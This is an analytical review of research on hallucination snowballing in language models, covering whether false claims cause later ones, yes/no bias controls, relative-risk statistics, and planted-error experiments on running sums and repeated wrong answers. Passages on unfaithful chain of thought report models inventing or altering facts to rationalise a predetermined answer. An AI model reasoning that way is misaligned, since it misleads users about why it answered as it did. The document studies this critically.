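GPT-4 rejected 92.5% of its false factorisations. If it would also have rejected 90% of true ones, the difference attributable to recognising errors would be only 2.5 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues don't report a rejection rate for true claims, so readers can't calculate the actual difference from their results. They also don't specify whether the model had to reject both factors or only one. If one was enough, a model that tossed a coin for each factor would pass 75% of the time.

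Some of the paper's other results are evidence against a general leaning towards "no". On flights and senators, all of GPT-4's wrong answers in the first stage were some form of "yes", and it gave them to 88% and 87% of the questions respectively. After naming John P. Hale in another false answer, it correctly confirmed that he represented New Hampshire, then correctly denied that he attended the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-3.5 accepted most of its own false factorisations. The models could still have leaned towards "no" on particular kinds of question, such as those about a single flight. But I find it hard to believe that this explains most of the results on flights, where the model only had to check a list.

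The evidence from the prime-number questions is weaker, because "no" is the wrong answer in the first stage and the right one in the second. A model that became more inclined to say "no" would make more errors and also appear to recognise more of them. GPT-3.5 changed in this way. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in March 2024, its error rate on primes had risen from 67.8% to 94.6%, and its rejection rate from 36.9% to 99.4%. It may have become better at division in the meantime, but the first-stage results give no evidence of that.

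Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, provide a control for the first stage. They took the 500 primes from the snowballing experiment, added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, and asked the models to think step by step. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 mostly ignored that instruction and called about 99% of the numbers composite. Its accuracy on the mixed set was 51%, but it would have been very low on a test with only primes and almost perfect on one with only composites.

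Their results also raise doubts about how well the step-by-step prompt worked on primes. The March version of GPT-4 followed the instruction and identified 98% of the primes, but it also called 29% of the composites prime and correctly identified only 70%. That is a poor result, because about two thirds of the composites in this range end in an even digit or a 5 and can be ruled out by the last digit alone.

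*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* responded to an earlier version of the paper, which had tested only primes, by testing 500 composites with no factor below 30. The March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" for these numbers. It typically listed the possible divisors and stated that none of them worked, without doing any division. Part of the improvement that Zhang and colleagues found on primes may therefore have been a change from guessing "composite" to guessing "prime".

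Research on later models strengthens the case for a control. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two options ("valid" or "void") and then as a yes-or-no question about the first option. In English, every model rejected the first option more often in the yes-or-no form. GPT-4o, for example, chose the second option 1,265 times out of 3,394 but answered "no" 2,145 times.

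Braun interprets this as a tendency to answer "no", whatever "no" means in context. But the counts seem to me to fit a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes. When the question was "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", "no" meant choosing the first option. GPT-4o had chosen that option 2,129 times in the neutral form but answered "no" to this question only 1,476 times, and the other four models also said "no" less often than their neutral choices implied. Either tendency would inflate the recognition rates in the snowballing experiment, where the model should have rejected every claim in the second stage.

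Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no", including current reasoning models. A result for GPT-4o therefore doesn't establish how the GPT-4 of 2023 would have answered, so each model needs its own control.

### Whether the first error caused the second

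Even if the models did recognise their false claims, this would show only that they could identify a claim as false in a new session, not that the earlier wrong answer had caused it. The second stage removes the wrong answer from the text, but it also makes the task easier, because the model has to come up with a factor of 9791 in the first stage and only has to check whether 13 is one in the second. A model might well invent a factor and later reject it even if it had made no earlier mistake.

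The wrong answer matters in one sense, because answering "No" when asked whether 9791 is prime calls for some support, such as a factorisation, whereas answering that it is prime does not. It is harder to tell whether writing "No" leads the model to produce the false factorisation, or whether the model was already likely to treat 9791 as not prime and this tendency produced both errors. In the second case the errors would have a shared cause, so this would not be snowballing.

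The step-by-step results don't separate the two, because the models usually avoid the first error when they reason before answering, and then have no false answer to justify. To separate them, researchers could write the first word of the answer for the model and compare the explanations after "Yes" with those after "No".

A wrong first word does not always lead to a false explanation. Chen and colleagues reproduce a reply in which the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 began with "No", went through the possible divisors of 17077 and correctly concluded that the number is prime. They say that this version tended to write "No" first, but they don't count how often a correct explanation followed. Their prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which may have made it easier for the model to contradict its first word.

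*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also provides evidence for the shared cause. The study used five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, which reasoned before answering, and recorded each model's internal activity just before it wrote its first word of reasoning. On three of the four tasks, a simple classifier could usually predict the final answer from this activity, with an AUC above 0.9 in all but one case. It did less well on the fourth, logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), where the models seem to have worked out more of the answer as they wrote.

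Cox and colleagues then changed the model's internal activity to push it towards the wrong answer. This often worked, and in many cases the model invented facts to support the answer. In one example, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then accepted an implausible sentence about him. No false statement in the text had led to this claim. Changing the internal activity was enough to produce both the false claim and the wrong answer, as would be expected if they shared a cause. But the change stayed in place while the model wrote its answer, so it may have affected the answer directly as well as through the reasoning.

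The same study also contains evidence that earlier text affects a model's answer. For each model and task, Cox and colleagues rewrote the reasoning for 50 correct answers to include a mistake pointing to the opposite answer. On a task about spotting anachronisms, every model changed its answer more than half the time, even though these models hardly needed the reasoning to answer correctly. This is better evidence of snowballing than the rejection rates, because only the earlier text changed and the question stayed the same. However, the false reasoning came before the wrong answer here, whereas in the 2023 experiment the wrong answer came first.

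### Newer models

The results of the March 2024 rerun were broadly similar to those of the original experiment. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 88.6% of the questions and GPT-4 on 75.9%, and both rejected more than 90% of their own supporting claims on average. Both are old models that answered first and explained afterwards. A reasoning model works through a problem before it answers, so it doesn't meet the condition of early commitment, but it may still be affected by errors in earlier turns.

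Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, ran a related test on 15 newer models, using a design that addresses the problem of fixed answers. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that swap the two things compared, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. One question in each pair has the answer "yes" and the other "no", so a model that leans towards one word will contradict itself.

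They asked each question ten times and flagged a pair if the model did far worse on one version and the error matched its general leaning on that type of question. The rates ranged from 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small allowance for reasoning. In many of the flagged pairs, the model had changed the facts, such as by giving the same film different release dates, which let it answer both questions the same way.

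These models wrote the false date before the final "yes" or "no", so a written answer can't have caused it. Arcuschin and colleagues think that the model often leans toward an answer first and then finds facts to fit. They acknowledge that the wording of a question may instead affect which facts the model recalls, and that a wrong date then causes the wrong answer. But in a median of 18% of flagged pairs per model, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed, which faulty recall can't explain.

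They also ran a test similar to the second stage of the 2023 experiment, using hard problems from the Putnam mathematics competition. In some solutions with a correct final answer, the model had skipped the proof, for example by testing one case and then claiming that it had examined them all. When the researchers showed DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet their own steps of this kind in separate sessions, the models judged them clearly illogical. One of the questions asked whether the step made an obviously invalid deduction, so a bias towards answering "no" would have hidden the error. Newer models can thus recognise bad steps in their own work, but these steps were not attempts to justify an earlier false answer, because the final answers were correct.

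## How one false claim affects the next within a long answer

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, so an early error has many more chances to cause later ones than it did in the yes-or-no questions of the 2023 experiment. The effect is also harder to measure, because claims in the same answer share a topic and vary in difficulty.

### Why one error might lead to another

One reason to expect this is exposure bias, the mismatch between the human-written text a model trains on and its own text, which it continues when it answers. After one mistake, the text it is continuing is less like its training text, so another mistake is more likely.

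Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, borrowed a result from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert. Let ε be the average error per token when the preceding text is correct, and T the number of tokens. The total error R then satisfies

T × ε ≤ R ≤ T² × ε

The expected number of errors in a text is at its lower limit if errors have no effect on each other, and at its upper limit if each error spoils everything after it. With an error rate of 1% per token and a text of 100 tokens, these limits are 1 and 100, though the upper limit is loose.

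To see where a real model falls in this range, they had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continue 20,000 Wikipedia excerpts for up to 512 tokens. They measured error as the gap between GPT-2's probabilities and those of a version trained further on Wikipedia, so it doesn't count false statements. The total error grew almost in proportion to the square of the length. It was 61% higher than it would have been without accumulation when the model always chose the most probable token, and 39% higher when it sampled at random. Much of this error may have been repetition, since about 90% of four-token sequences were repeats when the model always chose the most probable token, compared with 19% under random sampling.

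A model may also write a false statement because it fits an earlier one. If an answer says that the Harrow Bridge opened in 1941, it may go on to describe how the war delayed construction. Sun and colleagues express this kind of pull as a sum:

log P(o | s) = log P(o) + Σ Ψ(o, s̃)

Here o is a piece of output, s is the preceding text, and the sum runs over the word sequences s̃ in that text. Ψ(o, s̃) is the logarithm of how many times more likely o becomes when s̃ is present. If "1941" makes a mention of the war ten times more likely, it adds log 10 to the sum. The formula is a simplification because it treats the sequences' contributions as independent.

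Exposure bias should produce errors of every kind after text that is unlike the model's training data, while the pull towards consistency should produce errors that fit the first one. A sentence with a wrong date still resembles the training data, so consistency seems the more likely mechanism for factual errors.

### Evidence that models recover

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, questioned whether errors accumulate. They trained a small transformer on Wikipedia and had it continue either real text or text it had generated. If its earlier mistakes led to worse writing, it should have done much better after real text, and the advantage should have grown with the length of the preceding passage. On measures that compare wording with real articles, the advantage was about 1% or less and grew little or not at all between 20 and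 60 tokens. On a quality scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave the continuations 3.74 after 20 tokens of real text and 3.72 after 20 tokens of the model's own text.

Shuffling the words of the preceding text did more harm, with a loss of 6–10%, but the damage faded once the model had written some text of its own. He and colleagues call this self-recovery. The model recovered its fluency, but they did not check whether its continuations were true. Their results don't necessarily conflict with those of Arora and colleagues, who studied much longer texts and found that errors accumulated less under random sampling, which He and colleagues also used.

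Zhao and colleagues tested recovery from factual errors. They had GPT-4o write biographies, falsified the first sentence of each, and had the model write the rest again from the false version. In one case they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. The table shows the share of facts that their checks supported:

| Part of the biography | Original opening | Falsified opening |
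|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The false opening had almost no effect on the accuracy of the rest of the biography. The researchers changed the opening themselves, so the difficulty of the topic can't explain the result. But the test was mild, because most facts in the altered sentences were still true and little else in a biography depends on the exact date of birth. A false profession might have caused more errors, because the model would have had to describe a matching career.

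In Zhao and colleagues' study, the model's biographies became less accurate as they got longer, from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. The researchers attribute this mainly to the model running out of facts it knows well. When it wrote 400 words on only a person's early life or only their career, 86.0% of the facts were supported, compared with 88.3% when it split the 400 words between the two topics. The amount of preceding text made little difference. Accuracy in a section on someone's career was 92.5% after 100 words on their early life and 92.3% after about 400.

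### Measuring dependence between claims

A common measure of dependence is the relative risk:

relative risk = P(false | previous claim false) / P(false | previous claim true)

A value of 1 means that false claims are equally common after false and true claims, and a value of 2 means that they are twice as common after false ones. A hard topic can raise the value above 1 even without snowballing.

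*Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) reports this kind of association in GPT-3 passages that people had labelled sentence by sentence. A false sentence was more likely than a true one to have false sentences after it. The study uses this association to detect errors. A second model writes possible next sentences, and the detector considers them when judging the original one. This raised the average AUC of three detection methods by 0.6 to 5.9 points, depending on the method and model.

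Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring facts and almost none between facts further apart, an effect they call weak. When errors are rare, a small correlation can correspond to a large relative risk. If 9% of facts are unsupported, a correlation of 0.1 means that a fact is unsupported about 18% of the time when it follows an unsupported one and about 8% of the time when it follows a supported one, a relative risk of 2.2. Some of the correlation could come from splitting one mistake into two facts, such as an invented film role and its date.

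*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) gives the most detailed figures and covers open models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 families. To estimate the relative risk, the study had four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters answer prompts on 401 topics from LongFact++, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. The models answered from memory, with random sampling. Claude, with access to web search, then split each answer into claims and labelled each claim as supported or unsupported. No person checked a sample of these labels, so the results depend on Claude's accuracy.

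Chakrabarti counts unsupported claims as false. The table gives the share of claims that were false after a true claim and after a false one. "Mixed" answers contain at least one true claim and one false claim.

| Model | All: after true | All: after false | Relative risk | Mixed: after true | Mixed: after false | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 95% | 1.28 | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
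| Qwen3-1.7B | 44% | 84% | 1.93 | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 33% | 75% | 2.25 | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 65% | 2.85 | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

Restricting the analysis to mixed answers is meant to control for topic difficulty. It excludes topics on which the model gets everything wrong or everything right, which account for much of the association in the full set. Chakrabarti concludes that the remaining association can't be due to topic.

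That conclusion goes too far, because mixed answers also vary in difficulty. Suppose that half of them have 15% false claims, the other half have 60%, and no claim influences another. A claim is then false 51% of the time after a false claim and 29% of the time after a true one, a relative risk of 1.7. Qwen3-8B's figures are almost exactly the same. The assumed spread is also realistic. Its standard deviation is 1.07 in log-odds, the scale used in Chakrabarti's statistical model, which estimates 1.19 across all of Qwen3-8B's answers. Snowballing would also widen the spread, so this doesn't rule it out, but differences in difficulty alone could produce the observed relative risk.

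Difficulty can also vary within one answer, which the restriction does not address. A model may know a scientist's discoveries well but their childhood poorly, and claims about childhood usually appear together.

Looking only at mixed answers can also understate the association. A mixed answer with only two claims has one true claim and one false one, so a false claim can never follow another false claim. This matters less in longer answers.

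The rise in relative risk with model size is partly arithmetic. The smallest model is wrong 74% of the time after a true claim, so its relative risk could not exceed 1.35 even if every claim after a false one were false. The odds ratio avoids this ceiling by comparing P / (1 − P) instead of P. Calculated from the table, it is between 6 and 7 for every model across all answers, with no upward trend. In mixed answers, it rises from 1.4 to 2.3 between the two smallest models and then hardly changes, at 2.3 and 2.4, so there is little sign that dependence keeps growing with size.

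### Splitting the disagreement into bias and variance

Chakrabarti's explanation for the dependence compares each model with a larger one, which he calls the oracle. For a candidate token x, let p_M(x) be the model's probability and p_O(x) the oracle's. Their disagreement is

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

If each token counts in proportion to the model's own probability for it, then

average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

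The average of δ is the bias, and its variance is what Chakrabarti calls risk. Suppose a model gives 60% to the year 1932 and 40% to 1941, while the oracle gives 90% and 10%. Then δ is −0.41 for 1932 and 1.39 for 1941. The squared bias is only 0.10, but the variance is 0.77 because δ depends heavily on which year the model draws. On this account, variance at one moment becomes a lasting bias because 1941, once drawn, stays in the text and affects everything that follows.

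Variance made up 31% of the squared disagreement with the oracle for Qwen3-1.7B and 49% for Qwen3-14B. Both bias and variance shrank as the models got larger, but bias shrank faster. The oracle in these comparisons, Qwen3-32B, is also fallible, since about a quarter of its claims on LongFact++ lacked support.

At the start of the first false claim, the model's uncertainty and the standard deviation of δ both jump. The jump in uncertainty halves within one token, while the jump in standard deviation takes 3.4 to 4.6 tokens to halve. Chakrabarti infers that the model regains its confidence while it is still at high risk of further errors. The difference in timing also appeared with other oracles, including one from a different family, but it lasts only a few tokens. In the answers used for the experiment below, the models made about eight claims in 256 tokens, or one every 30 tokens or so,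 so either jump would have almost disappeared by the next claim. Uncertainty also remained at least as elevated, relative to its starting level, as the standard deviation did.

Random sampling can't fully explain the dependence. In a smaller test with 32 prompts, the models always chose the most probable token, and the relative risk in mixed answers was still between 1.4 and 2.1.

### Reducing the variance

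Chakrabarti next intervened while the models were writing:

1. The model and the oracle both calculate probabilities for the next token.
2. If the oracle's favourite token is one that the model underrates by an unusually large amount, the software intervenes for two tokens.
3. It adjusts the model's probabilities to reduce the variance of δ, for example by half, while keeping the average the same.
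4. The model continues writing, and Claude checks the later claims.

The adjusted probabilities are

q(x) ∝ p_M(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

where μ is the average of δ. The term with λ penalises tokens whose disagreement is far from the average, and ν brings the average back to μ.

The share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74% across six models. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 34.6% to 12.8%. The length of the answers and the number of claims stayed about the same. Increasing the variance didn't reduce errors in the Qwen3 and OLMo-3 models, so disturbing the text doesn't seem to be enough.

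These are best-case figures, because Chakrabarti picked the best of 12 settings for each model after seeing the results. They also come from only about 20 answers for each Qwen3 and OLMo-3 model. He describes the reductions as a ceiling, since the method needs a larger model running alongside the smaller one.

The oracle may also contribute more than the formula suggests. The penalty applies to both extremes of disagreement, but the model rarely generates tokens that are likely only under the oracle. The penalty probably works mostly by suppressing tokens that are likely under the model but very unlikely under the oracle. That would make each claim more accurate by itself, so the total number of false claims would fall even if no claim affected another. The experiment therefore supports the idea that risky token choices produce false claims, but it is weak evidence that one false claim produces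 the next.

A second experiment came closer to answering that question by changing only the tokens between two consecutive false claims. It prevented 21–60% of the second false claims. But Chakrabarti had selected pairs in which the second claim was false, so any change to the text could only reduce the number of errors. In the table of relative risks, 32–50% of the claims that follow a false one in mixed answers are true for the models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so drawing the tokens again without reducing the variance might have prevented about as many errors. The experiment did not include that comparison.

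### Why semantic entropy falls after the first error

Detectors based on semantic entropy treat variation in meaning among a model's answers to the same question as a sign of guessing. Chakrabarti adapted the measure to single claims by collecting 25 answers to the same prompt. A language program then judged whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the shares of answers in the three groups, then

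semantic entropy = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + q₃ ln q₃)

It is 0 when all the answers fall into one group and about 1.1 when they are evenly divided, and a high value is a warning sign.

The detector's average score on the first false claim in an answer was between 0.26 and 0.37 for the four Qwen3 models. The average was 28–34% lower on the false claims that came directly after it. These later claims were nearly four times as numerous, so the detector's warnings were weaker for most of the errors.

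According to Chakrabarti, the warning fades because the model is no longer uncertain once it has made the first error. Snel and Oh found a similar pattern within single hallucinated spans, where uncertainty is concentrated at the first token. But Chakrabarti's explanation doesn't fit semantic entropy as measured here, because all 25 answers start from the original prompt. They don't continue from the first false claim, so they can't reflect confidence that the model gained by making it.

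A simpler explanation is that later claims are more specific to one answer. Suppose one answer includes a fictional physics career for a singer and then names a prize that the singer won. The other 24 answers probably don't mention the prize, and the formula treats this as agreement, so the entropy is only about 0.17. That is also the average for Qwen3-8B on later false claims. Obscure true details could get low scores for the same reason, but Chakrabarti reports no figures for true claims.

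### Whether larger models are less reliable

Chakrabarti's abstract opens with the statement that bigger language models are less reliable. The evidence is the relative rise in false claims between the start and the end of an answer, which is much greater in larger models. The last column here applies that rise to the starting rate, so it is approximate:

| Model | False at the start | Relative rise | False at the end |
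|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% |

On these LongFact++ prompts, accuracy falls over the course of an answer by about 17 percentage points for the largest model and about 9 for the smallest. The largest model is still more accurate throughout, and its final claims are much more reliable than the smallest model's first ones.

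The relative rise exaggerates the difference between the models, because a low starting rate can multiply more before it reaches 100%. A model that starts at 63% false can rise by at most 59%. Chakrabarti's largest contrast is a 39-fold difference in decline on biographies between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-32B. In log-odds, which have no such ceiling, the larger model's decline is only about twice as steep.

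The claim has more support from WildHallucinations, a benchmark of people and things that came up in real conversations with chatbots. Qwen3-32B goes from 45% false at the start to about 85% at the end, and Qwen3-4B goes from 59% to about 82%. The two final rates are too close to separate statistically, and the test covered only 48 subjects, but the larger model's early advantage seems to be gone by the end. Qwen3-14B finished lower than both, at about 70%, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

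The decline may also occur because larger models run out of facts they have learned well, as Zhao and colleagues suggest for GPT-4o, rather than because earlier false claims cause later ones.

All of Chakrabarti's models answered in English with their reasoning mode off, without retrieved documents or earlier turns of conversation. Reasoning could let a model remove a false claim before it writes its answer, and retrieved documents could help it return to accurate claims after a mistake.

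### Answers written from a source

Late errors are also common when models write from documents, as they do in much of RAGTruth. Yang and colleagues found that the support score declined toward the end of a Llama 3.1 model's summaries of Wikipedia articles, scientific papers, medical papers and government reports. The decline was stronger in long summaries than in short ones. In 45-sentence summaries of medical papers, the score fell below 0.5 near the end.

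The scoring method may account for part of the drop. The program compares each fact with one passage of the source at a time and keeps the highest score, so it could undervalue a correct statement that combines several passages, as closing sentences often do. But human summaries didn't show the same late drop, so the scoring method is unlikely to be the whole cause.

Yang and colleagues also tested four ways to prevent the decline, using sources of about 7,000 tokens. The ordinary Llama model averaged 0.74 over the first four fifths of a summary and 0.64 over the last fifth. A method that summarises the source in chunks and then merges the results nearly closed the gap, scoring 0.77 and 0.75. AdaCAD, which adjusts the model's word choices to follow the source more closely, raised the score for the first four fifths to 0.80 but left the last fifth at 0.64.

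The chunk method's success would be expected if errors spread, because the model does not see the mistakes in one partial summary when it writes the next. But each partial summary is also shorter and covers less source material, which could reduce late errors even if no error caused another. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy by position but did not report how often one false statement followed another, so the relative risk for source-based text cannot be calculated from their results.

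Hallucinated spans cluster in Llama 2 70B's RAGTruth answers, but differences between tasks could explain nearly all of the clustering. In Snel and Oh's counts, 744 of the model's 2,314 answers contained a hallucinated span, and 346 of those (47%) contained at least two. If spans fell at random across all the answers, only about 18% of the answers with one span would have a second. But the model hallucinated in 84% of its business descriptions and in less than a third of its other answers. If spans fell at random within each task at the corpus's published rates, the share would be about 45%. This comparison is approximate because the counts cover only part of the corpus.

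## Experiments that plant errors in the history

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that in language models' written reasoning, a step was wrong 8.9% of the time after a wrong step and 3.1% of the time after a correct one. As with long answers, such counts don't show whether the difference comes from snowballing or from a mixture of easy and hard problems.

Experimenters can isolate the effect of earlier errors by planting them in the history. They ask the same question at the same turn, after a history of the same length, and change only the share of earlier replies that are wrong. Any rise in the model's error rate must come from the planted errors.

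Without planted errors, it is unclear why accuracy falls over many turns, even when the questions stay equally hard. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had three models keep track of budgets, stock and other quantities over 100 turns, with questions that did not get harder. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. When a program replaced the history with a correct summary of the current state, accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher. But the summary also shortened the input and gave the model a correct starting point for every turn, so Şenol treats the result as a test of a remedy, not of the mechanism behind the decline.

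### What constant errors would look like

A long task can fail even if no error leads to another. If a model gets each turn right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of completing t turns without an error is pᵗ. The number of turns at which that chance falls to s is

H = ln s / ln p

A model with 99% accuracy per turn has a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without an error and a 37% chance of completing 100. At 99.9% accuracy, it has a 50% chance of completing 693. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation to argue that small gains in accuracy on short tasks can make a model useful for much longer ones.

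In this baseline, accuracy per turn stays at 99%. Self-conditioning means that accuracy per turn falls because the history contains the model's own errors.

### A running sum with false totals

Sinha and colleagues wanted a task so easy that a model could fail only by becoming less reliable over many turns. They gave the model a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. The user then sent one word per turn, and the model replied with only the running total of the words' numbers.

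Turn accuracy counts only the new mistakes a model makes in each turn. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, the correct running totals are 88 and 57. If the model replies 89 and then 58, its second turn still counts as correct because it added −31 properly to its previous total.

Distinguishing new errors from inherited ones matters because models readily carry old mistakes forward. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number a long series of records, and it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one of the numbers in the model's history. Sixteen to 20 steps later, the model was still counting on from the false number in all 20 runs, so every count after the change was wrong even though the model had made no new mistake.

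On the running sum, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 8 billion parameters or more were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce that result, but accuracy actually declined as the runs went on. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they did only one of these tasks, but they did worse when they also had to maintain a total.

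To find out why turn accuracy declined, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's replies with artificial ones in the same format and made a chosen share of them wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. If A(t, e) is the accuracy at turn t after a history in which a share e of the replies is wrong, the decline has two parts:

loss from length = A(1) − A(100, 0)

loss from self-conditioning = A(100, 0) − A(100, e)

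Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors in the history rose.

Larger models coped with length but not with errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect even at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they became less accurate as the share of false totals in it increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. Models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a long list of false totals is another false total.

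These histories can contain far more errors than a good model would produce, so the measured effect may be larger than the effect in normal use. Suppose that a model errs on 1% of turns after a clean history and on 51% after a history made up entirely of errors, and that its error rate rises linearly with the share of errors in the history. In an ordinary conversation, its error rate x would settle where x = 0.01 + 0.5x, which is 2%. A collapse in accuracy under planted errors is therefore compatible with a modest effect in normal use, unless the first few errors cause most of the increase. Models that err more often after a clean history would accumulate mistakes sooner, and their error rates would rise more.

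### Reasoning models

The Qwen3 models did not self-condition when they reasoned before each reply. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right answer instead of continuing the preceding text. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers.

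That last observation is puzzling, because a running total requires either the previous total or all of the earlier numbers. If the models ignored their earlier answers, they must have added everything up again. Reasoning models can do such long sums (GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions in a single turn), but turn accuracy would count the true total as wrong if it followed a false one. Either the researchers scored this test against the true total, or the models relied on the earlier answers more than their reasoning suggested. In the first case, the result shows that the models can recover from false totals by recalculating, provided the history contains all the original numbers.

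Gemma 3 models told to think step by step wrote out their working but still self-conditioned. A program had written faulty working for the earlier turns, and the researchers left it in the history because the models stopped showing their work when it was removed. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the Qwen3 models resisted self-conditioning because of their training or because their earlier working was missing from the history.

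The result also does not hold for all reasoning models. In *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro lost accuracy with its reasoning switched on. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that a wrong draft in the prompt impaired some reasoning models.

### Checking the total, or hiding it

Sinha and colleagues also tried to prevent self-conditioning by having the model check its last total before each new addition and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. This made the Gemma 3 models more accurate at first, but the checks filled the models' context windows, and accuracy then collapsed sooner than without them. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited. They often failed at the check itself, sometimes because they made arithmetic errors while recalculating.

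Hiding old turns worked better. Gemma 3 12B sustained the task for longer when it could see only the most recent turns, and the fewer it saw, the better it did. This fits self-conditioning, since a shorter history contains fewer errors, but hiding turns also removes the harm caused by length itself. The method suits a running sum unusually well because the model needs only the last total. It would work less well for a user who asks about something from ten turns ago.

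### From sums to facts

Each total in a running sum depends on the previous one, whereas most facts in a conversation about the Harrow Bridge do not depend on its opening date. However, a false total gives the model no reason to get the next addition wrong, since adding −31 to 89 is as easy as adding it to 88. A false date can lead to further errors because it can make another false statement consistent with the conversation so far.

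The sum therefore tests whether a text full of mistakes makes a model generally more error-prone. It provides little evidence about the model's tendency to stay consistent with earlier text, which is the more likely cause of factual errors. In the biographies that Zhao and colleagues falsified, one wrong opening sentence had almost no effect on the accuracy of the rest. A single wrong birthday is a much weaker treatment than dozens of wrong replies, so this finding is compatible with the results on sums, but the numbers from one setting shouldn't be applied to the other.

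Sinha and colleagues looked for the effect in more realistic work by reading annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks, searching for cases in which an agent repeated an earlier mistake until the attempt failed. They estimated that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures on GAIA, which poses questions that call for web searches and other tools. The figure was 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. In one WebShop failure, the agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results.

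These are shares of failed attempts only. The researchers planted no errors, so an agent that searches badly ten times may be following its own bad example or may just be bad at searching. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that whether a step is correct in such tasks is a matter of judgement, which is why they built the artificial task.

A test on ordinary tasks suggests that a model's own replies do less harm there than in planted-error experiments. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, took 2,973 finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit. They replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The score rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many of the deleted replies were presumably correct or useful, so this figure reflects the net effect of the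 model's earlier replies, not the effect of their errors alone. Still, the small gain is a reason to doubt that planted-error results carry over in full to everyday use.

### Giving the same wrong answer again

The running sum has a new answer at every turn, but Nam and colleagues repeated the same question. They wrote a history in which the user poses a problem, the model gives a wrong answer, and this exchange recurs up to ten times before the user poses the problem again. In another version, with no history, the user suggests the wrong answer along with the question. They call the result "pigeonholing" because the context confines the model to a narrow set of answers.

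They tested seven open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The planted answer was one of the three wrong options, chosen at random. If it had no influence, about 33% of the model's wrong answers would match it by chance. The table shows the percentage that did:

| Model | 2 planted replies | 5 planted replies | 10 planted replies | 1 suggestion by the user |
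|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45 | 94 | 98 | 35 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70 | 90 | 99 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58 | 65 | 75 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67 | 83 | 90 | 61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66 | 80 | 90 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 72 | 77 | 74 |
| Qwen3 4B | 87 | 90 | 94 | 47 |

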